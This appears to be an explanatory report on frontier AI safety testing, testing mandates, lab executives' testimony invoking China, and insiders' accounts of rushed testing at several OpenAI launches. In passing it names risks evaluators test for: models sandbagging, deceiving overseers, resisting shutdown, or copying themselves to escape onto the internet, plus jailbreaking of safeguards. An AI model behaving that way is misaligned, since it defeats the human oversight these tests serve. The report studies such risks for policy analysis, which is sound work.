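# AI Labs' Public Talk of China and Insiders' Accounts of Rushed Safety Testing

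## Safety testing before release, testing mandates and the two races

Pre-release testing checks a new AI model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer offers it to users. It matters most at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. American labs do much of this testing voluntarily, and since 2024 lawmakers in Washington and several states have tried to make it mandatory. Executives who ask for light regulation often argue that rules that slow American companies would help Chinese ones. People inside the labs who describe particular hurried launches mostly attribute the rush to American competitors, investors and launch dates.

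### From the end of training to release

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. In post-training, the lab trains it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Safety testing overlaps with post-training and continues after it. The lab tests successive versions, adds safeguards such as filters on what users may ask, tests again, writes up the results in a document called a system card, and decides whether to release the model.

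The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, describes this as a loop. The lab identifies the risks a model could pose, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and starts again. After a bad result late in the process, the lab therefore has to repair the model and run another round of tests.

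The chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model

Testers assess the risk of weapons and cyberattacks mainly by measuring what the model can do. For loss of control, they also look at how it tends to behave, for example whether it deceives the people who oversee it. They also test the safeguards by trying to persuade or trick the model into doing things it would normally refuse, which is called jailbreaking.

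Measuring a dangerous ability takes time because a model can score low for reasons other than lacking the ability. The testers may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools, or it may have held back during the test, which researchers call sandbagging. The chapter therefore calls for testers to draw out at least as much ability as a real attacker could, if need be by retraining the model or using a version with few or no safeguards. Even then, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Further searching can only raise that bound, so a tester who stops early will tend to report a model as safer than it is.

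### Who does the testing

Internal teams do most of the testing. They have the computing power, the unreleased versions of the model and the knowledge of how the lab built it. A small group of third-party testers also examines models, usually at the lab's invitation. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often specialise in particular risks. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. The paper includes their exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic among its examples of deeper access.

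Most outside testers see much less, usually only the model's replies to their questions, and have no access to its internal workings or training data. The lab decides whether to give them access, sets the terms in confidential contracts, and can influence the timing and scope of the tests and what the testers may publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades labs' published safety policies, gave one policy 25% for third-party replication of tests. That lab had promised outside testing of its safeguards only when it judged that a release warranted it.

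Participation in outside testing is uneven too. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside testers, that Google DeepMind disclosed less about its own, and that Meta, Mistral and xAI were more variable. They knew of no third-party testing of a Chinese model before its release.

### Why a fixed launch date squeezes testing

Final testing comes near the end of the work on a release, and earlier steps often overrun. An overrun delays the launch if the date can move, but leaves fewer days for testing if the company has booked an event or promised customers a date.

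Under the European Commission's chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks and that their time is "often compressed to days", whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. If a lab plans 25 business days between the final version of a model and its launch, and post-training overruns by three weeks, ten business days remain, half the European figure. The lab can then postpone the launch, run fewer tests, or test an earlier version and assume that the results carry over. The last option is common, but changes to a model during an evaluation can invalidate the results already collected. Outside testers also lose days to software faults and to limits on how many questions they may send.

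A lab with a short final testing window may still have tested carefully, since it can run lighter tests throughout development and the European code lets it reuse earlier assessments that still fit the model. But a short window removes the time to act on unexpected results. A tester who finds a serious problem two days before a public launch would have to ask the company to cancel it.

### Kinds of testing mandate

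A testing mandate is a legal duty to test a model before release, whether or not a regulator can block the release. Proposals differ greatly in strictness. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a progression in which labs first share their own test results, independent bodies then run tests, and regulators eventually decide whether a high-risk model may be released. Liability, which courts impose after harm has occurred, falls between compulsory testing and regulatory approval.

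**Disclosure of a lab's own tests.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The act has two central duties, according to an analysis for the California Legislature: a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report includes a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of any third-party testers, according to the National Law Review. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*.

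SB 53 thus leaves the choice of tests largely to the lab, then holds the lab to its published commitments. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. They add that California still needs better ways to check what companies report. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports transparency as the right starting point.

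**Mandatory testing.** Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* has required providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The requirement applies to any company that puts such a model on the European market, so the leading American labs are already subject to a testing mandate. Those that follow the voluntary code must complete a full risk assessment before release and bring in independent testers, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified tester can be found.

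The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. A recent package of delays to other parts of the Act did not change that date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though its notice on enforcement powers says it prefers to begin with technical talks. A lab does not need the Commission's consent to launch a model.

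No American state yet requires independent tests. Massachusetts may become the first. Its Senate passed a requirement in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill, but the House version has no equivalent. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the two chambers were still negotiating in early December and that the bill will fail unless they agree by 5 January.

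**Liability for skipping tests.** Under a liability rule, a company that releases a model without reasonable testing risks paying for the harm that follows. California nearly adopted such a rule in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required companies to test large models for serious dangers (Myrow, 2024, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*) and, according to the United States Studies Centre, imposed liability if a model caused serious harm. Technology companies fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as overreaching. He then commissioned the expert report that led to SB 53. In Congress, a House Democrat has circulated a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

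Whether liability is stricter than compulsory testing depends on how large the damages and fines are. A liability rule never stops a launch, and a lab that expects no harm may ignore it. But damages after a disaster could far exceed a fixed fine, and a court would judge the quality of the tests knowing what harm had occurred.

**Prior approval**, the strictest form, bars a lab from releasing a model until a government agrees. Medicines work this way in the United States, where approval before sale became compulsory after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. The closest AI bill in Congress is the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand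 over code, training data and the model itself on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill would require developers to take part in the programme, but it would not make release depend on the result. The department would give the developer a report, and within 360 days it would recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licences. The bill has not become law. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that its sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

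Other senators were discussing a stronger power that same month. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a plan to make companies responsible for safe design and to involve federal courts in enforcement. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would also override, or preempt, state AI laws. Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The early-access framework that a US executive order called for in June 2026 is voluntary on paper, and no federal statute requires a lab to test a model before release.

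### The commercial race and the interstate race

There are two AI races, though people who argue about these laws often speak of one. In the commercial race, a lab that launches after a rival may lose subscribers, look weaker to investors and find it harder to hire. Testing suffers in this race because, as Brundage and colleagues explain, buyers cannot easily see how well a company has tested its model. A careless developer can therefore make much the same claims as a careful one while spending less. Commercial pressure also leads companies to test, because a public failure would hurt their reputation.

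In the interstate race, governments compete for economic and military advantage, partly through the labs. Politicians usually invoke this race when they argue against regulation. Solender reports that in a September 2026 post, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax and wrote that President Xi had announced that China would do nothing to stand in the technology's way. The usual measure of this race is the lead, the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Launching a day before a competitor's event may matter a good deal to a company but barely change the lead.

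The two races also differ in whom an American law can reach. A requirement to hold back every new model by 20 business days would apply equally to all the American labs and could leave their order unchanged. A Chinese lab that did not sell in the United States would not be bound by it, and might gain about a month if delaying a model's release also sets the United States back in its race with China. Much of the dispute over testing mandates depends on whether a delayed release has that effect.

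A single launch can still be part of both races. When OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference, it drew attention away from a domestic rival and set a new standard for Chinese labs to match. An executive could honestly tell a Senate committee that such a launch was part of the contest with China, and an engineer could honestly tell a reporter that it was an attempt to get ahead of Google.

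Establishing whether the reasons executives give governments match the reasons insiders give for rushed testing requires evidence about particular decisions. It is harder to say what a mismatch would mean for policy. It might show that labs cite China as a convenient argument against rules they dislike for other reasons. But a warning about China could be correct even if no lab had ever cut a test short because of it.

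## What AI executives tell governments about China

AI executives make their case to governments in hearings and official submissions, so anyone can check who brought up China, what they were responding to, and what they were asking for. The best-known remark is from a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called prior approval of AI models "disastrous".

### The Senate hearing of May 2025

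The Senate Commerce Committee called the hearing "Winning the AI Race". The news site Tech Policy Press published the exchanges in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Altman testified beside Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. The chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, opened by saying that America had to beat China. He then presented Europe as an example to avoid, contrasting its "command and control policies" with America's "entrepreneurial freedom".

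Cruz later asked all four witnesses who was winning, America or China, and how close the race was. Altman said American models were the best in the world, though "not a huge amount of time" ahead. He said the country needed infrastructure and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" to stay in front. After the others replied, Cruz said that "standards" was often a code word for regulation, and he compared California's vetoed SB 1047 to a motor vehicle office for registering AI models. He asked how harmful it would be to winning the race if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

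Neither man named China in that second exchange, but it was still the context, because Cruz had just asked about it and Altman said he was expanding on his earlier answer. His explanation went beyond approval. A company needs computing power, algorithms and data to build the best models, he said, and America could fall behind if its rules on training data were uncompetitive or if it failed to build infrastructure and make chips at home. He said that if rules kept American companies from building the products people want, customers would choose "a better product made from somebody else". He did not estimate how long approval would take or how much of the American lead it would use up.

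Cruz's question also rested on a doubtful premise. The EU's AI Act requires testing but does not make companies wait for a regulator's consent, so the policy Altman condemned was stricter than the European law. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who spoke next, said he knew of nobody on his side of the committee who wanted European-style pre-approval.

In his introduction to the transcript, Lima-Strong gives the remark a wider meaning. He writes that Altman called it disastrous to require developers "to vet their systems before rolling them out", which would take in every kind of testing mandate. Altman's other answers were more mixed:

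- Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, "some policy is good", but added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far.
- Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether rules should depend on the level of risk. Altman said that made sense to him.
- John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about voluntary evaluations by independent experts. Altman called outside testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process and said they found things that the company had missed.
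- Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the federal standards agency, NIST, needed to set standards. Altman said he did not think so, though it could be helpful. The other three witnesses said yes.

Altman thus opposed prior approval and supported voluntary outside testing. Nobody asked him about a testing requirement that lets companies decide whether to release. Smith came closer to supporting one. He agreed with Altman about prior approval and warned that such requirements, "including at state levels", would slow innovation. But when Cruz asked at the end about overriding state AI laws, Smith listed "pre-release reviews" among the areas where the federal government should lead.

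Senators made most of the explicit connections between China and regulation. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said the lead over China was down to about six months while states such as California and Texas were considering burdensome AI laws. She asked Altman how a patchwork of state rules would affect American competitiveness. He said it would be "quite bad", that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, and that it was in nobody's interest for American companies to slow down. He asked for a single, light-touch federal framework. He again accepted the senator's framing without mentioning China himself.

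His most concrete example of a regulatory delay came from Europe. He told Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, that OpenAI had an in-joke about announcing a great new product "not available in the EU", because models had to go through a long process there before release. He described European users as the ones who suffered, because they received products some months late. He did not say that the process had slowed OpenAI's research or helped a Chinese company.

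When the witnesses did bring up China, they mostly talked about electricity, chips and exports. Intrator said that China was spending heavily on AI infrastructure, and asked for faster permits and more energy. Smith warned senators never to underestimate how many power plants China could build. He also argued that the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted, citing the Chinese company Huawei's early success selling 5G networks. Su worried that countries unable to get American chips would buy Chinese ones.

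In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) never named China. He wrote that an American-led version of AI had to prevail over "an authoritarian one", and he most stressed the need for infrastructure: chips, training data, energy and supercomputers. He did not ask Congress to reject safety testing.

### Altman's earlier support for licensing

On 16 May 2023, two years before he called prior approval disastrous, Altman asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for something very close to it. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He also agreed that an agency should be able to take a licence away.

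John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, then asked each witness for specific reforms. Altman proposed three, the first being a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability. Each model would also have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that the licensing body could be American or global. Altman also presented long testing as a mark of care, telling Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that OpenAI had spent well over six months on GPT-4 after training it.

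China came up in 2023 as well. Altman raised it himself when Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about the dangers of creating an AI agency. Altman said an agency might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and might burden small companies and open-source developers with rules that only a large company could afford to follow. He offered both as mistakes to avoid in designing the agency. Welch said that nobody should build an AI system without a licence and independent tests, just as nobody may build a reactor without a licence, and Altman called it "a great analogy". When Graham said that regulation would never quite work without dealing with China, Altman answered that there had to be some controls with global effect. He had told Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, that America could use its power over the supply of chips to bring other countries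 in.

The two positions are not exact opposites, because the licence Altman proposed in 2023 was only for the most capable systems, whereas Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general. Altman had told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the threshold for a licence might depend on the computing power used in training or, preferably, on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He also told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was meant for when AI approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across many fields, and that this might take a long time.

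In 2025, however, Altman wrote in his prepared statement for the Commerce Committee that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his 2023 reasoning, a date that close should have made licensing more urgent, but he did not bring it up at the hearing.

Chinese competition alone cannot explain the change, since Altman had already considered it in 2023 and still supported licences. A narrower lead over China might have changed his mind, or the change of government might have. Trump had made it a priority to remove what he saw as barriers to AI, and Lima-Strong describes industry leaders as having changed their stance since 2023. Altman gave Schatz a more general explanation, saying that he had "learned more about how the world works" and now worried more about regulation going too far.

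### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI had made its fullest argument about China two months before the hearing. In February 2025 the White House asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a statement of national policy. OpenAI replied on 13 March in a document signed by Christopher Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. He said the recent release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

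Lehane listed several advantages that China had, including "regulatory arbitrage". He used the term, which usually describes companies moving their business to wherever the rules are loosest, for a gap in enforcement. An American state can pass a law for all AI developers, but the law is easier to enforce against a company in California than against one in China. The American company then pays to comply while its Chinese competitor may not. Lehane argued that this cost could weaken both the economy and national security.

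The argument works best for Chinese companies with no staff or assets in the United States. How much it matters depends on how much money and time compliance takes, and Lehane estimates neither in his discussion of state laws. He cited 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, but that figure covers every kind of AI bill and is little help in estimating the burden of the few on frontier model safety.

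Lehane proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", through a single office under the Commerce Department. The government could offer secure testing sites, help develop standards for evaluating frontier models, share classified information about threats, and check foreign models for hidden access. In return, companies that took part would receive protection from liability and from state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws.

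Lehane gave SB 1047 as his example of such a rule. Newsom had already vetoed that testing bill, so Lehane was guarding against later bills like it. Here OpenAI applied its argument about China directly to a testing mandate. Lehane argued that state rules in general helped China, included a testing bill among the rules Congress should override, and offered voluntary testing in its place. He did not write that safety tests take too long or that a Chinese lab would gain from them.

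State laws were only one of five subjects on which he invoked China:

- On exports, he wanted to keep China in a group of countries barred from "democratic AI systems", while making it easier to sell to most others.
- On copyright, he argued that Chinese developers would train on protected works whatever the law said, so American ones needed the freedom to do the same.
- On infrastructure, he called for enough energy and computing power to compete with resources that the Chinese state could command.
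- On the government's own use of AI, he pointed to China's ambitious targets for its administration and military.

Some of these requests would loosen rules on OpenAI, and others would tighten rules on foreign buyers. The same warning about China supports all five, so readers can learn little from it about how much any one request matters to the race.

Altman was also calmer about DeepSeek than his company had been. When Cruz asked in May how important it was, Altman said "Not a huge deal", although he expected more good models from its researchers. Both statements can be true, since Lehane had written that R1 was at best equal to several American models and mattered mainly as a measure of the competition. But a senator would have found the submission more alarming than Altman's answer.

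The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Altman warned US officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", a comparison with the American programme that built the atomic bomb. That was five years before ChatGPT and long before DeepSeek existed. A senator or an official cannot check a report of a secret state programme the way they can check claims about R1, which anyone can download and compare with American models.

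### What the other companies asked for

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic answered the same White House request, and *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, quotes from all four responses (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). The companies agreed that America should lead in AI, but they wanted different things from the government, and these differences tend to reflect their businesses.

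**Google** came closest to OpenAI on state laws. It asked the administration to support overriding state laws that affected frontier models, because a "fragmented regulatory environment" would slow development. In the passages that Carvão and colleagues quote, Google based its argument on the burden of inconsistent rules and did not mention China. Google also supported publishing technical reports on models, as long as companies did not have to reveal trade secrets, and wanted stricter rules for riskier uses.

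**Meta** also complained of an "unworkable regulatory environment" in the states, but it cited China mainly to defend open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta was then the best-known American developer of such models. It opposed export controls on them, arguing that the controls would weaken the United States and give rivals like China an advantage. IBM, which also releases open models, similarly argued that strict regulation of open-source systems "will only slow our ability to win this technological ...".

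Microsoft named China alongside Iran, North Korea and Russia as a source of emerging threats. In response, it wanted American defence and intelligence agencies to adopt more American AI, which Microsoft could supply through its cloud services for classified work. On safety, it argued that people had to trust AI before they would use it widely, asked the government to fund NIST properly, and supported voluntary frameworks.

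Of the four, **Anthropic** was the most worried about foreign rivals and the most supportive of compulsory tests. It asked for tighter export controls on computing power and on some model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. It also wanted treaties with countries that smugglers might send chips through, and warned that the theft of even one frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". It wrote that if evidence showed AI systems posed critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems". It wanted the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and to build up its own ability to evaluate models.

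Anthropic's submission shows that a company can take the race with China very seriously and still accept at least a conditional testing mandate limited to national security. If a model could help an enemy attack the United States, testing it for that ability is part of the competition. OpenAI cited China to argue for overriding a state testing bill. The two labs disagreed about what the government should do about China, and their shared belief in the threat did not determine their views on testing.

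Anthropic also had commercial reasons for its position. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and it did not share Meta's interest in letting open models circulate freely. But companies usually have an incentive to ask only for rules that bind others, and the testing requirement Anthropic requested would have applied to Anthropic itself.

The strongest objections to compulsory assessments came from investors. The venture capital firm True Ventures called state requirements to assess the effects of algorithms a "gut punch to startups" that would "significantly restrain American competitiveness". These requirements mostly covered how companies use AI to make decisions about people, and had little to do with whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon.

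### Attempts to study the rhetoric systematically

Quotations from a few companies could be misleading, but two groups of researchers have studied larger bodies of material. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to classify all 10,068 comments that the White House published in April 2025. They also read 45 submissions closely, 16 of them from large technology companies.

The model assigned each comment to a type of organisation and to up to two of six "worldviews". These included accelerationists, who want speed and light regulation; safety advocates, who worry about catastrophic risks; and national security hawks, who treat AI as a strategic asset. The researchers had first compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed on about 99% of organisations and 85% of worldviews, and the researchers chose Gemini because it was cheaper. They discarded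 485 comments as vague, off-topic or unserious. Of the remaining 9,583, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from what the researchers called civil society, which included private individuals, trade associations and banks.

They found that technology companies broadly supported American leadership and minimal regulation but disagreed about much else. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon leaned towards accelerating AI development, while Microsoft and IBM emphasised trust and documentation more. Advocacy for safety was "largely absent" from industry, except at Anthropic. Civil society groups cared more about accountability, civil rights and copyright, and tended to welcome state laws that the companies wanted Congress to override.

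The study is a good guide to what companies wanted, but it cannot show how often they used China as an argument against testing. The researchers coded worldviews and did not count mentions of China. Their definitions would also make any such count unreliable. Their instructions to the model listed "compete with China" and "cut red tape" as typical phrases of an accelerationist. Another instruction told the model to label any comment about a global AI race as that of a national security hawk. A company could therefore receive the same label whether it cited China to ask for more testing or for less. Agreement between the two models is also weak evidence of accuracy, since both could make the same mistake.

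Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, instead analysed 15 hours of spoken testimony from six hearings on AI that the Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, starting with the one where Altman supported licences. She grouped passages of about three lines by theme and identified three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. She calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

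Her examples show that witnesses could cite China against strict rules either because it might win the race or because it had strict rules of its own. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead". Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects faked media, described Chinese regulation as an example of too much state control and warned senators not to copy it. Cruz used Europe as his example of heavy regulation in 2025.

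Leach argues that such talk made close regulation look un-American and shut out criticism. She chose her passages to illustrate themes and does not report how common each theme was, and her count of witnesses varies between 21 and 16. She also quotes Altman as saying that a new law should not stop innovation by small companies and open-source developers, and treats this as a defence of "unfettered AI development", but leaves out important context. The transcript shows that he was explaining whom a licensing requirement should exempt, and that he went on in the same answer to propose that the most powerful systems "need to be licensed in a very intense way".

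Together, the two studies suggest that the industry often raised competition with other countries when it addressed Washington between 2023 and 2025, usually alongside requests for light regulation. Neither study separately examines the narrower claim that a legal duty to test models would let China catch up. In the hearings and submissions, that claim mostly appears as part of a broader complaint about state laws or prior approval.

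### Lab leaders' support for slowing down in 2026

By September 2026, several lab leaders publicly supported slower AI development. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this support amounted to an illegal agreement. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI's Altman had told Lummis that slowing down was in nobody's interest.

A leader who supports a slowdown can no longer object to a testing mandate merely because it takes time. The leader can still cite China, however, and may want American labs to slow down only if Chinese labs do too, or only while the United States keeps a safe lead. Altman leaned towards the first condition in 2023, when he told Graham that controls on AI needed to have global effect. A national testing law would not meet that condition unless China adopted something similar. Such a law could be compatible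 with the second condition if testing took less time than the United States could lose while keeping a safe lead.

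## What insiders say caused rushed testing at particular launches

Unlike executives who testify in Washington about AI policy in general, employees and outside testers who talk to reporters describe particular launches. They say how many days they had for testing, who set the date and sometimes why. The most detailed accounts are about four models that OpenAI released between May 2024 and December 2025.

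Complaints about haste at OpenAI go back at least to the release of ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without informing it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Goldman (2025) recalls in Fortune that ChatGPT's success set off a "code red", or internal emergency, at Google, which released its own chatbot, Bard, within months.

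### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The launch was its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined these as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people.

That summer, three anonymous people described the tests to the Washington Post, in a story the Sun Journal also carried. They said members of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Testers did the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees. The company had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Many employees expected the model to pass, and were dismayed mainly that OpenAI treated its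 new safety procedure as an afterthought.

The Post's sources blamed the rushed testing on the launch date and the leaders who chose it. The sources did not say why the leaders wanted that date, and did not name any rival.

A representative of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, defended the tests to the Post. He said he saw in April that time would be short and raised it with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks so that it could start testing as soon as the model arrived. It lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time.

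The fallback plan made a fixed date less dangerous, because OpenAI would not have had to choose between cancelling its event and presenting an unsafe model if the tests went badly. But the plan could work only if the tests revealed a problem before 13 May and the advisers had time to recognise it.

*Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that OpenAI scheduled its event for 13 May, the day before Google's I/O developer conference, to draw attention away from Google and stop anyone from concluding that Google was pulling ahead. Fortune's sources said OpenAI knew Google would announce new AI features at I/O and might preview a model similar to GPT-4o.

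One of these sources said the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day to finish. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she said the date could not change.

The nine days and the Post's single week may well be the same period, because the nine days before the Monday launch were one working week and the weekends on either side. Even if the teams worked through both weekends, they had less than half the 20 business days in the European Commission's later guidance.

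The two articles differ on whether the testers finished. The preparedness representative told the Post that one week was enough to complete the tests, though he admitted the timing had been "squeezed". According to Kahn and colleagues, the teams had not fully completed or verified their work by launch day, but had reached a preliminary view that the model was safe.

A dispute followed over OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o as a "medium" risk for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's views or get them to do things. According to one source, a safety researcher found after the launch that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold and might deserve a "high" rating. OpenAI had said it would not release a model rated high on any measure.

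OpenAI replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and did not reflect the model's real risk. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used GPT-4o safely. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without the scores or a description of the flaw. Safe use by many people is weak evidence about persuasion, since people might never notice or report that a chatbot had misled them. But even if OpenAI was right, the public already had the model while its staff were still arguing about a rating that could have stopped the release.

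OpenAI also denied that Google had affected the timing, telling Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determined its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with what the preparedness representative told the Post. If readiness alone had set the date, the team could have moved it when it saw in April that time would be short, and would not have needed a substitute model. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, made a more limited defence to the Post, saying that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful, and that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The representative remembered the team's conclusion as "Let's not do it again", and Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

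The evidence that Google influenced the date is fairly strong. Kahn and colleagues attribute the claim to more than one source and say they independently confirmed parts of a timeline the Wall Street Journal had already reported. OpenAI also held its event one day before Google's, which is consistent with the claim.

Two former employees criticised the company under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term control of AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had left in February 2024, so he was describing earlier products. The Post does not quote either of them blaming a particular competitor.

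### o1, September 2024

OpenAI released o1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering, on 12 September 2024. Kahn and colleagues report a different motive for this launch. According to one source, Altman pushed to release o1 almost immediately after training, mainly to prove to potential investors that OpenAI still had more capable models than its competitors. The company was then trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion.

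The source did not say how many days the testers had. Some employees objected that the model performed too inconsistently and was not safe enough to release. Many of the teams reporting to Murati thought nobody had properly turned it into a product, and the source said their objections were overruled.

About three weeks after the launch, the post-training team was still refining o1, work that normally ends before a release. The earliest users may therefore have had a version with weaker protections. However, OpenAI had released only a less capable "preview" and a smaller "mini" version, and continued work is less surprising after a preview than after a finished release.

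The investor explanation is less certain than the one about Google and GPT-4o, because it depends largely on one anonymous person's view of what Altman wanted, and a motive is harder for outsiders to check than a conference date. Other sources did tell Fortune that pressure to impress investors had affected testing at both launches. OpenAI could also have wanted both to impress investors and to beat rivals, since investors were judging it against them. Kahn and colleagues do not say which competitors Altman had in mind, but DeepSeek did not release R1 until the following January.

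When Fortune asked about o1, OpenAI provided a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. They said the release had "demonstrated rigorous evaluations" and that the company had delivered the model safely. The part that Fortune published did not mention investors or the release's timing.

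### o3, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release o3, a more capable successor to o1. On 11 April the Financial Times reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The report was based on accounts from eight people familiar with the matter. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or third-party testers and says the o3 timetable left less than a week for testing.

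The sources compared this with GPT-4, which they said they had six months to test before its 2023 release. They discovered some of its worrying abilities only after two months. A person testing o3 at the time called the new timetable "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

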